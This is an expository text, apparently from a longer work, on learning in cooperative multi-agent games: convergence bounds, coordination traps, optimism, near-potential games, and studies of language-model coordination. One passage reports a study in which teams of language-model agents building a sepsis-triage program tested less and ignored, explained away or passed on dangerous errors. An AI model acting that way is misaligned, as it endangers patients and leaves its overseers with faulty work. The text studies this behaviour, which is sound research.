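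Leonardos and colleagues use this property to prove that agents converge when they all update at once, each following the gradient of its own value. In a Markov potential game, as in gradient play with actions, these separate updates add up to gradient ascent on Φ. Because Φ is smooth, each round with a small enough step size raises it by at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance that the policies move. Since Φ is also bounded above, the shortest move in the first T rounds is at most a constant times 1/√T.

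When a move is short, no agent's reward rises steeply in any allowed direction of policy change. By gradient domination, no agent could then gain much from any change to its own policy, so the joint policy is close to a Nash equilibrium. The agents therefore get within ε of an equilibrium at least once in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε².

Gradient domination holds for one agent at a time, with the others' policies fixed. It does not compare a joint policy with the team optimum, so the theorem guarantees only a Nash equilibrium. In the matching example, the agents may therefore end up both choosing b, which is an equilibrium but not the team optimum. The earlier proof that every equilibrium is optimal fails here at its last step, which requires joint concavity.

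### How much experience it takes

The guarantee of Leonardos and colleagues also has a very large constant. The number of rounds is

16nγD²SAΦₘₐₓ / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²),

where n is the number of agents, S the number of states, A the largest number of actions any agent has, and Φₘₐₓ the largest value of the potential. Suppose two agents with two actions each share a reward between 0 and 1 in a game with ten states and γ = 0.9, so that the potential can reach 10. For an ε of 0.1, the formula gives about 58 billion rounds, even if D has its smallest possible value of 1. As a worst-case bound, it does not predict how long a typical team needs.

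Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, reduced the bound by changing the update. An ordinary policy slope is proportional to how often the agents visit a state, so they learn slowly in states that they rarely see. Ding and colleagues remove that factor, and their bound no longer depends explicitly on the number of states. Agents with a common reward get the best version, in which the number of rounds grows with

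DAn / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²).

In the example above, this expression is 4 million, to be multiplied by a constant that does not depend on the game.

These results assume that agents know their slopes exactly. Agents who estimate them from experience need many more trials. Leonardos and colleagues proved an upper bound on the required experience proportional to 1/ε⁶, where ε is the error. Ding and colleagues lowered it to 1/ε⁵, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 32 instead of 64. The best possible exponent is still unknown. *Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games* (2024) cites a proof that the required experience must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε², which is a factor of 4 when the error is halved.

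In most of these methods, agents also hold their policies fixed while they collect data, and they often restart the game between updates. Working robots usually learn in one continuing run, with every member of the team changing its behavior as it goes. Etesami gives the first convergence bound for this setting. At each step, each agent observes the state and a single sample of its own cost, and updates its policy only for that state. After T steps, the average gap to equilibrium shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−2/15), so halving it takes about 180 times as many steps.

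The bound does not contain D, which can grow with the number of states, and it covers games that only approximately have a potential. But it includes an error that never shrinks and that depends on how strongly one agent's action can affect the next state, so the guarantee is informative mainly for large systems in which each agent has little influence on the state.

### When agents cannot see the state

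If agents do not see the whole state, learning can stop at a policy that is not even a Nash equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues give an example that amounts to a cart on a track with three positions: left, middle and right. At each step, an agent that cannot see the cart pushes it one position to the left with probability p and otherwise one position to the right. The cart stays put if it is already at the end it is pushed toward. The team earns 1 whenever the cart is at either end.

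In the long run, the cart spends a fraction

1 / (1 + p/(1 − p) + (1 − p)/p)

of its time in the middle. At p = 1/2 this is 1/3, so the team earns 2/3 per step on average. At p = 1/4 it earns 10/13, or about 0.77, and as p approaches 0 or 1 the reward approaches 1. But the slope at p = 1/2 is exactly zero, although 1/2 is the worst value the agent could choose. Pushing left helps when the cart is on the left and does equal harm when it is on the right. Since the agent cannot tell these cases apart, the two effects cancel.

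An agent that estimates its slope from noisy experience would soon drift away from 1/2 and then improve steadily, so this trap is easy to escape. The example still matters because equal probabilities are a common starting point, and because the convergence proof depends on zero slopes implying an equilibrium, which is false here.

One remedy is to let agents remember. In *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) study agents who each choose an action based on their own last m observations and the actions they took between those observations. The method works if old information matters less over time, a condition called filter stability. When two different beliefs about the state are updated with the same new action and observation, the difference between them must shrink by at least a fixed fraction. If the difference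 halves at each step, it falls to about a thousandth of its original size after ten steps, so an agent that remembers only those ten steps loses little by forgetting the rest.

Jordan and Kamgarpour also require that each agent's actions affect only its own state and observations, so no agent can signal to another by acting, the way the first agent does in Witsenhausen's problem. Under these conditions, agents who learn without communicating come close to a Nash equilibrium. The work required does not grow exponentially with the number of agents, but it does grow quickly with the length of the memory. With two possible observations and two actions, ten observations and the nine actions between them can form 524,288 different sequences, and an agent needs a rule for each. The result concerns approximate equilibria, so it doesn't contradict the proof that finding a team's best rules is NEXP-complete.

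### Rewarding randomness

Zhang and colleagues remove the traps by paying agents to randomize. They add to the team's reward a weight ι times the entropy of each agent's policy. For an agent that plays a with probability p, the entropy is

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is 0 when the agent is certain and highest, at about 0.69, when p is 1/2.

In the matching example, the entropy terms curve downward at a rate of at least 4ι in each agent's probability, and the product 3pq curves upward at a rate of at most 3. So if ι is at least 0.75, the new objective is jointly concave and the game has a single equilibrium. The table shows the policies agents can settle on and their rewards, excluding the entropy bonus.

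| Weight ι | Probability of a | Team's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 or 0.9997 | 0.95 or 2.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 1.97 |
| 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.66 |
| 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.98 |

A small weight barely moves the trap. A weight of 0.4 removes it and reduces the team's reward very little, even though the objective is still not concave. Raising the weight further only makes the agents act more randomly.

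Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem for games with states that requires an entropy weight large enough to overcome the sharpest curvature of the average reward. The theorem also assumes that no action's probability ever falls below some fixed level. Under these conditions, the agents' policies approach the best policy for the altered objective, apart from errors due to limited data, simplified value estimates and ignoring distant agents. The proof uses a cautious estimate of the entropy's curvature, which would require a weight of at least 1.5 in the matching example. At that weight, the team earns 0.98 at the global optimum, slightly less than in the trap that the entropy was meant to help it avoid. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the need for strong entropy limits the method.

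A team could instead start with a moderate weight and gradually lower it to zero. In the matching example, agents who start at 0.4 would finish at both-a. But that depends on the rewards, since randomizing favors the safer action when a failed attempt at the better one is heavily penalized.

### Letting agents see each other's actions

The trap also disappears if the agents choose in order and each sees what the earlier ones chose. Suppose the second agent in the matching example sees the first agent's choice and copies it. The first agent then expects a reward of 2 from a and 1 from b, so it chooses a. In general, a chain of such policies can produce any joint distribution, including one where both agents choose a half the time and both choose b the other half, so the team can again do anything a single controller could.

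A stricter test than Nash equilibrium requires the second agent's rule to be the best response to every choice the first agent might make, including choices it never makes. If the second agent has learned to play b whatever it sees, the first has no reason to switch from b. Both always playing b is then a Nash equilibrium, but it fails the stricter test because the second agent should answer a with a.

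The drawback is the size of the policies. If ten agents have five actions each, the last one needs a rule for almost 2 million (5⁹) combinations of earlier actions in every state. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Tang and Jing, 2025) shows that agents often need to see far fewer of the earlier actions. When the team's long-run value is a sum of terms that each involve only two agents, each agent has to see only the actions of earlier agents who share a term with it or with anyone who chooses later. If the terms link the agents in a line and they choose in that order, each needs to see only the action of the one before it. In a ring, each needs to see at most two.

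The outcome depends on who sees whom, as well as on how many agents are seen. In one example, three agents in a line earn 2 if all choose 0 and 1.2 if all choose 1. If the second agent sees the first and the third sees the second, the first can switch to 0 and the others will follow, so only the better outcome is stable. If the middle agent sees both ends but the ends do not see each other, all choosing 1 can also be stable. When one end switches to 0, the middle agent may follow, but the other end stays at 1 and the team earns no more than before.

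Finding the order that requires the least observation is NP-complete, so Ding, Tang and Jing use a fast approximate method. They tested the approach in traffic signal control and the video game StarCraft II, where the value only approximately splits into pairs. Robots that use this approach have to send their choices to one another before acting, and those at the end of a long chain have to wait for the others.

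### Rewards for how often states are visited

Some goals do not fit a reward for each step. For example, a patrol team may have to divide its time among sites in set proportions, so no single visit is right or wrong in itself. Gemp and colleagues introduced convex Markov games in 2025 to cover such goals. In these games, an agent's utility is a concave function of its visit frequencies, the discounted shares of time it spends in each state taking each action. An ordinary Markov game is the special case in which the function is linear.

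For a single agent, the problem is concave in the frequencies, though still not in the policy. If the agent picks one of two policies at random at the start, its frequencies are the average of the two policies' frequencies. A single policy that randomizes in each state can produce the same average, so the achievable frequencies form a convex set.

With several agents, whether the problem is concave depends on how the reward combines their frequencies. Suppose two robots spend shares p and q of their time at the first of two sites, and the team wants the shares to add up to 1. The reward −(p + q − 1)² is jointly concave in p and q, so every equilibrium is optimal. Every equilibrium is also optimal in longer tasks if each robot's actions move only that robot and the reward is smooth and jointly concave in all the robots' separate frequencies. The theorem for concave potentials then applies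 with the frequencies in place of the actions.

Now suppose the team earns 1 whenever the robots are at different sites at the same moment. If they choose independently, the expected reward is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

The expected reward is 1 at (p, q) = (1, 0) and at (0, 1), but only 0.5 halfway between them, so it is not concave. The robots' separate visit frequencies do not show how often their visits coincide, and the probability that they coincide is a product of those frequencies. At p = q = 0.5 both slopes are zero, so robots that split their time evenly are at an equilibrium worth half the optimum.

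*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) extends the framework to utilities that depend on every agent's frequencies. Each utility must be concave in the frequencies, but it can also depend on the other agents' policies, and that dependence need not be concave. The matching example and the two-site game both satisfy these conditions, so the conditions don't rule out traps. A further difficulty arises when one agent's actions affect another's movements. Each agent's frequencies then depend on everyone's policies, and the achievable combinations of frequencies need not form a convex set.

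Gradient domination provably still holds for each agent separately, provided that every state comes up with some probability. A joint policy is therefore a Nash equilibrium whenever no agent's gradient offers an improvement, as in ordinary Markov games. If the game has a potential and agents know their gradients, they get within ε of an equilibrium in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². Agents who learn from data need an amount proportional to 1/ε⁴ with a simulator that can start from any state, and to 1/ε⁵ if they can only observe their own runs. If the utilities depend on the whole team's frequencies, agents must also exchange estimates every round.

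## Why can agents with the same reward still fail to coordinate?

A game can have several good joint actions, and each agent controls only its own part of a joint action. Agents that learn together have time to adapt to one another, but agents that trained with different partners may choose parts of different joint actions and earn little together, even if each knows how to earn the highest reward.

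Agents that share a concave reward can still fail to coordinate. Without the effort penalty, the load example's reward for two robots is −(x₁ + x₂ − 10)², which has many optima. If the first robot aims for (10, 0) and the second aims for (0, 10), each gives 10, so the total is 20 and both receive −100.

### Partners from different training runs

Ordinary training can produce such mismatches. The reward here always has the same slope in both robots' efforts, so gradient play never changes the difference between those efforts. A team that starts at (4, 0) ends at (7, 3), and a team that starts at (0, 4) ends at (3, 7). Both teams earn 0. If they swap their second robots, the new pairs play (7, 7) and (3, 3) and earn −16 each. When the starting efforts are random numbers between 0 and 10, swapped pairs earn −8.3 on average.

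A strictly concave reward has only one optimum, so all teams that finish training choose the same joint action, and robots from different teams can work together. The small effort penalty described earlier, 0.01 times the sum of the squared efforts, is enough to make the optimum unique. However, with that penalty and a step size of 0.25, a team's total effort is almost right after one round, while the difference between its robots' efforts shrinks by only 0.5% per round and takes about 920 rounds to fall to 1% of its initial size. Until then, a team can earn nearly the maximum reward with robots that would do badly in another team.

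Having many optima is harmless if agents can combine their parts from different optima and still reach an optimum. For example, if a task needs an effort of at least 4 from each robot and extra effort doesn't lower the reward, robots from different teams still succeed together. When parts can't be combined this way, the agents need a convention, a rule that picks one optimum for everyone, such as driving on the right.

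*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) examines whether agents can learn a convention by playing repeatedly. In one of its games, two agents each earn 10 if they choose the same one of two actions and 0 otherwise. The agents soon learned to match, settling on each action in about half of 100 trials. An agent from one trial would therefore match a partner from another only about half of the time, and each would earn about 5 on average.

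An unequal optimum such as (10, 0) has a further weakness. The robot that gives 0 has learned to rely on its partner, and two such robots together would do none of the work. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) found this kind of free-riding in teams trained with a standard method, where each agent was penalized for its own effort, and they regard it as one reason why such agents fail with new partners. They instead train each agent to prepare for the worst its partner might plausibly do, treating behavior as less plausible the more it differs from the partner's actual behavior. For two agents with symmetric rewards, they prove that if the agents are cautious enough, both have nearly the same effort penalty in every equilibrium. Teams then divide the work more evenly, which also makes their members easier to exchange.

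### The climbing game

Agents that learn together can fail to reach even a unique optimum if mistakes along the way are heavily penalized. In Claus and Boutilier's climbing game, both agents receive the same reward, shown in the table.

| Row agent's action | Column agent plays a | Column agent plays b | Column agent plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

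The agents earn the most, 11, when both choose a. At first they do not know the rewards, so each tries its actions at random. Against a partner choosing at random, the row agent averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3 from a, −5.7 from b and 1.7 from c. The column agent averages −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7 from the same actions. Both come to favor c, which gives them 5.

From there they improve one at a time. While the column agent keeps choosing c, the row agent switches to b, which earns 6. The column agent then switches to b too, which earns 7. Neither can now gain by changing its choice alone, because that would earn at most 6, so they stay at 7 and don't reach 11.

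Wei and Luke (2016) call this problem relative overgeneralization in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*. Agents prefer a poor equilibrium because their actions in it do better against arbitrary actions by their partners. In the matching example, agents settle on the poor equilibrium only if they start out favoring b, but in the climbing game they do so even if they start with no preference among the actions. If the column agent split its other choices equally between b and c, it would have to choose a more than 61% of the time before a became the row agent's best action.

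Knowing the rewards does not solve the problem. Claus and Boutilier compared agents that track only the results of their own actions with agents that also see what their partners do and learn the whole table. The better-informed agents did not do much better, because they still rated each action by its average reward against their partner's past behavior. Claus and Boutilier proved that both kinds of learner almost surely reach an equilibrium if they keep exploring but do so less and less, though it may not be the best one. The decline in exploration also slows them down, since an agent with long experience of a partner choosing c needs a lot of contrary evidence before it expects b. (Log-linear learning, which never stops exploring, would favor the optimum in the long run.)

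### Optimistic learning

An agent can escape the trap by giving less weight to low rewards, because they may be due to its partner's exploration. The simplest method, distributed Q-learning, rates each action by the best reward it has ever brought. A milder method uses the best reward from a few tries.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give optimism a precise form. Their method rates an uncertain reward r by

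(1/β) ln E[exp(βr)],

where β sets how much extra weight high rewards get. As β approaches 0 the rating becomes the ordinary average, and as β grows it approaches the highest possible reward. The table applies these ratings to the row agent's actions in the climbing game, against a partner who chooses at random.

| Action | Average | Best of three tries | Risk-seeking, β = 0.2 | Best ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
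| a | −6.3 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 11 |
| b | −5.7 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 7 |
| c | 1.7 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 5 |

All three optimistic ratings put a first, and they do so for the column agent too.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested their method on two agents that each move around a ring of four positions. The agents earn the most when both are at position 2, but they receive −10 if one slips to position 1 or 3. Meeting at position 4 earns less, but slips there are penalized less. Agents that maximized average reward spent most of their time together at 4, while optimistic agents spent most of theirs together at 2. These agents could calculate their ratings exactly. In a second test, agents had to learn from samples how to keep a ball centered on a table they tilted together. Optimism made much less difference there. The best optimistic version averaged 169.2 over ten runs, against 167.1 for ordinary Q-learning.

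Optimism, or rating each action by its best reward, does not help agents choose between equally good optima. In another of Claus and Boutilier's games, two agents earn 10 if both play a or both play c, 2 if both play b, and −10 if one plays a and the other plays c. Optimistic agents rate a and c equally. If each picks one of these at random, they match half the time and average 0, which is less than the 2 they would earn by both playing b. Claus and Boutilier then had each agent multiply an action's best reward by the estimated chance that its partner would play the matching action. With this change, the agents reached an optimum every time, but the method requires them to see each other's actions.

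Random rewards are a more serious problem. Suppose each agent in the climbing game has a fourth action whose reward is 20 a tenth of the time and −5 otherwise, whatever the partner does. Its average reward is −2.5, but an agent that remembers only the best reward rates it 20, far above action a. Its risk-seeking rating with β = 0.2 is 8.8, also above the rating of a.

Wei and Luke deal with noise by making agents optimistic only at first. Their lenient learner initially ignores most rewards that are lower than expected, then ignores fewer of them each time it repeats an action. At the default settings, it ignores 98% of these rewards at the start and about 5% after using an action 1,000 times. By then it rates the action by roughly its average reward.

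One study compared seven methods on the climbing game and on two versions in which some or all of the rewards were random but had the same averages. Distributed Q-learning ranked first in the original game, fifth when some rewards were random and fourth when all were. The lenient learner ranked fourth in the original game and second in both random versions. Ordinary Q-learning ranked sixth in all three, and no method solved the fully random version completely.

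The best amount of leniency depended on how noisy the rewards were. With the best settings, the learner's chance of ignoring a disappointing reward fell to 37% after about 4,000 uses of an action in the original game, 2,200 in the partly random version and 1,200 in the fully random one. An agent that does not know how noisy its rewards are cannot choose the best setting in advance.

Optimism also depends on what the partner does. If the partner has already settled on b, choosing a earns −30. Qu and colleagues recommend caution when meeting unfamiliar partners, which would favor c in this game because its worst result is 0.

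### Language models that cannot communicate

A language model can read the rules of a game instead of learning the rewards by trial and error, but it still has to guess what its partner will do. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in about 53,000 games, each played only once. The players in each game were separate copies of the same model, and they knew this but could not communicate. The study rotated the action labels so that a habit of picking the first option would not look like coordination. A score of 1 meant the best joint result, −1 the worst, and 0 the result of the worst Nash equilibrium in which all players follow the same strategy.

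Copies of the same model tend to choose the same action, which helps in two-player games that reward matching choices but hurts in games that require different ones. Several of the smaller models scored below −0.5 in games that require different actions, close to the worst possible result. In the earlier two-site example, where a team earns 1 only if its two members are at different sites, copies that follow the same strategy always earn 0 if it picks a definite site, and average at most 0.5 if it randomizes. To do better, they need some difference between them, such as one being player 1 and the other player 2. Not all models have this difficulty. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of two larger commercial models in the study, scored at least 0.86 in the games that require different actions.

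Larger groups did worse. The researchers formed two teams of two or three agents each, using only the 11 smaller models because of the cost. In a game that rewards the two teams for making similar choices, the two best models scored 0.13 with two actions. With three actions, one of them fell to −0.12, and most models scored below 0 in nearly every kind of team game. With two players, going from two actions to ten had made little difference. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that agents in a team have to consider many more ways their teammates might split up among the actions.

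People coordinate without talking by choosing options that stand out, which Schelling called focal points. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions from earlier experiments in which people tried to pick the same answer as someone else. When the instructions asked players to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on questions first used in Amsterdam but clearly worse on a set from Nottingham. The models did poorly when the natural answer depended on culture, but asking them for the option most culturally relevant to humans brought them up to or above the human level. Models from the same family matched one another more often. Longer reasoning did not help, and sometimes led to an arbitrary choice such as the first option in a randomly ordered list.

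A safe action can make a convention unnecessary. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* with a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. The team's reward is 10 for a right guess and −10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal by leaving a light on or off, which doesn't reduce the reward, or remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal, which reduces it by 5. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

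The light can mean cat or dog, and either convention earns 10 if both players use it. If they use different conventions, they lose 10. Removing the wall always earns 5. If the players agree on the light's meaning with probability q, signaling earns 20q − 10 on average, which is more than 5 only if q is above 75%. Strangers with no reason to prefer either meaning agree half of the time, so signaling earns them 0 on average and Alice should remove the wall.

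Many of the models signaled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro recognized that the light's meaning was arbitrary but still chose "on" for cat as the usual reading, while GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean dog. Telling models that their partner was an identical copy made most of them less cautious but didn't give them a consistent convention. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of cases to about 5%. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy when they weren't told their partner was a copy. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast often failed in seven of nine simple coordination tasks. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were more likely to remove the wall when they thought longer, while GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2.

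Hayler and colleagues also tested an instruction that developers could agree on before their agents meet. It tells an agent to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention or on roles that the players could swap. With this instruction, models in Cat & Dog consistently removed the wall and earned 5. It lowered the failure rate in six of the nine tasks for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. Like the small effort penalty, it gives up some of the highest possible reward so that strangers will choose compatible actions. But it also made agents too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option in tasks where they could have worked out a convention as they played.

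### Agents that do not act on the shared reward

The common-reward model predicts both problems, mismatched conventions and poor equilibria. It also assumes that each agent judges its actions by their effect on the whole team's reward, which real agents may not do. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single language-model agents with teams of nine copies of the same model. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, who had no direct contact with one another.

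One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. In the test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of at least $1,445. The program could not meet both requirements, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up for savings.

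The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams of Claude Mythos Preview than for a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. The researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts, which showed that teams tested the finished program less often than single agents and so discovered fewer of its dangerous errors. Teams were also less likely to try to fix the errors they found, and some agents ignored the harm, explained it away or left it to someone else. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. In a statistical analysis across models, differences in testing, discovering and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap.

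Uncertainty about who should check could produce some of this behavior even among agents that all care about the team's reward, but the model limits how much of it can persist at an equilibrium. Suppose a single check by anyone prevents a harm that would reduce the team's reward by L, and each check reduces it by c. If the chance that nobody checks were above c/L, any agent that sometimes skipped the check would raise the team's expected reward by always making it. So at a Nash equilibrium, that chance is at most c/L, which is 1% if L is 100 times c.

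Agents that have never worked together may not be at an equilibrium, and each may wrongly expect another to check. The remedies that Srinivasan and colleagues tried partly fit this explanation. Giving one programmer responsibility for the safety of the whole system and authority to change any file often helped. This works like a convention about who checks. Telling every programmer to take responsibility did not reliably help. However, the explanation does not fit agents that saw an error and explained it away, because they were not waiting for a teammate to fix it. They seem to have treated their assigned part of the program as the whole job, although the team's goals covered the finished system.

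The most reliable remedy combined the safety lead with a document from the manager setting out safety requirements for the whole system. The document alone gave a modest improvement and hardly changed how often agents tested the program. The researchers infer that it made the agents' design choices more cautious.

The evidence for diffusion of responsibility was weaker in another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Teams scored 3 to 17 points below single agents on safety, but differences in testing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The study tested only Claude models. The tasks also lacked a single shared reward, because the instructions did not say how much extra cost was worth one more detected case. A team that caught fewer cases than a single agent may therefore have weighed cost and detection differently, rather than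 failed to maximize a shared reward.

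## What if the agents' rewards are not quite the same, and can an observer tell?

Agents can settle down reliably and still settle in the wrong place. Suppose that each of two robots in the load example counts only its own effort, and counts it at three times the team's rate, perhaps because its software protects the battery. Robot i then acts on

−(x₁ + x₂ − 10)² − 3xᵢ².

Leaving the partner's effort out of a robot's reward does no harm, since the robot cannot change it, but tripling the weight on the robot's own effort does. Each robot's best response is then a quarter of what its partner leaves undone instead of half, and both settle at an effort of 2. The team's reward, which does not triple the weight on effort, is then −36 − 8 = −44, compared with −33.3 at the optimum.

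The game still has a strictly concave potential, −(x₁ + x₂ − 10)² − 3x₁² − 3x₂², so (2, 2) is its only equilibrium. The robots converge faster than before when they take turns, because each best response cuts the error to a quarter instead of a half. An engineer who watched them settle quickly and return to the same point after every disturbance would see no sign that anything was wrong.

Small errors in the weight cost very little.

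| Rate at which each robot counts its effort | Effort of each | Team's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | −36 |
| 1 (correct) | 3.33 | −33.3 |
| 1.1 | 3.23 | −33.4 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −37.5 |
| 3 | 2 | −44 |

Strong concavity limits the loss in general. Suppose the team's reward curves downward at a rate of at least ρ in every direction, and let ε be the size of the gap, at the equilibrium, between the slopes the agents follow and the true slopes of the team's reward. At the equilibrium, the agents' own slopes give no gain in the direction of the optimum, so the team's reward can rise at a rate of at most ε when they start moving straight toward it. The curvature lowers that rate along the way, so the total gain over a distance d is at most εd − ρd²/2, which never exceeds ε²/(2ρ). For the robots at (2, 2), each true slope is 8 and each perceived slope is 0, so ε² = 8² + 8² = 128. With ρ = 2 the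 bound is 32, and the actual loss is 10.7.

Rewards can also differ because each agent judges its own interests correctly. Suppose the two robots belong to different owners, and each owner bears the full penalty for a shortfall plus its own robot's effort. The robots still stop at 3.33 each, which gives the owners −44.4 between them. But a shortfall now hurts two people, and efforts of 4 each would give −40. Each robot free-rides a little on the other. (How an engineer should design individual rewards is a separate matter.)

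### Games that almost have a potential

In the examples so far the agents had an exact potential, even if it was the wrong one. Often a game has no exact potential, and the question is how far it can be from having one before the agents no longer settle.

Cheng, Deng and Ma (2025), in *Networked Digital Public Goods Games with Heterogeneous Players and Convex Costs*, answer this for people who contribute to shared resources such as open-source software. They compare the slope of agent i's reward in its own action with the slope of a candidate potential in the same action. Each agent's slope may first be multiplied by a fixed positive weight. The game is near-potential if the difference between the two slopes changes by at most σᵢⱼ for each unit that agent j moves. The size of the mismatch is the largest singular value of the matrix of the σᵢⱼ, which is the most that the matrix can stretch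 any vector. If the potential is strongly concave and its smallest downward curvature c exceeds this size, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and gradient play in continuous time approaches it exponentially fast from any starting point. This works because the mismatch can add upward curvature of at most its own size, so some downward curvature remains in every direction.

In the load example, suppose each robot overestimates its partner's effort by a factor of k. Robot i then acts on −(xᵢ + kxⱼ − 10)² − xᵢ². The slope of this reward differs from the slope of the team's reward by 2(k − 1) for every unit of the partner's effort. The team's reward has c = 2, so the condition is k < 2. At k = 1.5 the robots settle at 2.86 each, and the team's reward is −34.7. At k = 2.5 there are three equilibria. If the robots start from zero and take turns, the first gives 5, the second counts this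 as 12.5 and does nothing, and the team's reward stays at −50.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If only the first robot overrates its partner, with k = 3, the mismatch is 4 and the condition fails, but there is still only one equilibrium, (0, 5), which is also worth −50.

The condition also does not guarantee a good equilibrium, because it limits how the mismatch varies, not how large it is. If each robot's reward included an extra bonus of 10 per unit of effort, the slopes would be off by the same amount everywhere, and every σᵢⱼ would be zero. The robots would still converge, but to an effort of 5 each, which is worth −50 to the team.

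Another way to measure the mismatch is to compare gains instead of slopes. An α-potential game has a single function P such that, whenever one agent switches actions, its gain and the change in P differ by at most α. An exact potential game has α = 0. Where P is highest, no agent can gain more than α by switching. If the game is finite and agents switch one at a time, only when they gain more than α, every switch raises P, so they eventually stop. In the altered Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, the gains around the cycle of four switches add up to 1, while the changes in any function P must add up to 0. The gain and the change in P must therefore differ by at least 1/4 for some switch. Spreading the error evenly makes the difference exactly 1/4 for every switch, so the smallest possible α is 1/4.

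Guo and colleagues extended the idea to Markov games. Their Markov α-potential games include teams whose common reward has been slightly perturbed, as well as congestion games whose resources change over time. Etesami's bound for learning in one continuing run, described earlier, covers these games. If the agents hold their policies fixed while they gather data, the average gap to equilibrium after T steps shrinks faster, roughly as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many steps instead of about 180. In both cases, some error remains however long the agents learn, and part of it grows with α. In the general analysis of continuing runs, other factors multiply α, but if the potential is itself the long-run total of some function of each step's state and actions, α is simply added once.

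### How much mismatch learning tolerates

Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, tested this in finite games. They list every switch that a single agent could make and the agent's gain from it. A method that Candogan and colleagues published in 2011 splits these gains into the changes in some function and a remainder that only circulates, as in matching pennies. "Potentialness" is the size of the first part divided by the sum of the two sizes. It is 1 for an exact potential game and 0 for matching pennies. In the altered Prisoner's Dilemma, the circulating part is 1/4 on each of the four switches, so its size is 0.5. The first part has size 2.6, so the score is about 0.84.

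One study drew a million random games for each combination of agent count and action count, and scored how close each game was to a potential game. In each round of learning, all agents at once shifted probability toward actions that were doing better. Among games with at least one strict equilibrium, where any agent that switched actions alone would lose, the agents rarely reached an equilibrium if the score was below 0.4 and mostly did if it was above 0.6. Larger random games had lower scores on average, so a large game with no particular structure is seldom close to a potential game.

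Games from economics have more structure. All-pay auctions, in which losing bidders also pay, scored low, and the learners did not settle. First-price and second-price auctions scored higher, as did contests where the chance of winning is proportional to the bid, and in these games the learners settled. This pattern has been observed but not proved. The score is also hard to compute for large teams, because the matrix it requires grows exponentially with the number of agents.

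A high score predicts that agents will settle, but they may not settle on cooperation. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, which scores exactly 1, the learners ended at mutual defection.

### Agents that misjudge gains and losses

People misjudge rewards in systematic ways. According to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, they judge outcomes against a reference point, feel a loss more sharply than an equal gain, and give too much weight to small probabilities.

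Suppose two people share the load of 10, and each regards an effort of up to 3 as normal. Effort beyond 3 feels like a loss and counts double. At (3, 3), a little more effort from either person would reduce the shortfall penalty at a rate of 8. The true effort penalty would rise at a rate of only 6, so the extra effort is worthwhile, but to the person making it the rate feels like 12. Both stay at 3, and the team gets −34 instead of −33.3. Any factor above 4/3 gives the same result, so the team would do no worse here even if both people felt the loss tenfold.

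Krishnan K.S. and colleagues built their model for people whose rewards are not quite the same. Agent i's reward is aᵢ times a shared benefit, plus a private reward as the agent perceives it. The game's weighted potential is the shared benefit plus the sum of each agent's perceived private reward divided by that agent's aᵢ. An agent that cares little about the shared benefit has a small aᵢ, so its private reward gets a large weight in the potential and has a large influence on where the group ends up.

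Prospect theory also holds that people often take risks to avoid losses, which makes the perceived reward curve upward below the reference point. The potential may then not be concave at all. Krishnan K.S., Malfoy and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Global Equilibria in Non-Concave Prospect Theoretic Games*, replace concavity with a condition named after Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz. In its simplest form it requires

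½‖∇P(x)‖² ≥ μ(P* − P(x)),

where P* is the highest value of the potential and μ is a positive constant. Wherever the potential is far below its peak, its slope must be steep, so every flat point is a maximum. The function −x² − 3 sin² x meets the condition although it is not concave. Over an unlimited range, −log(1 + x²) does not, because it levels off far from the peak.

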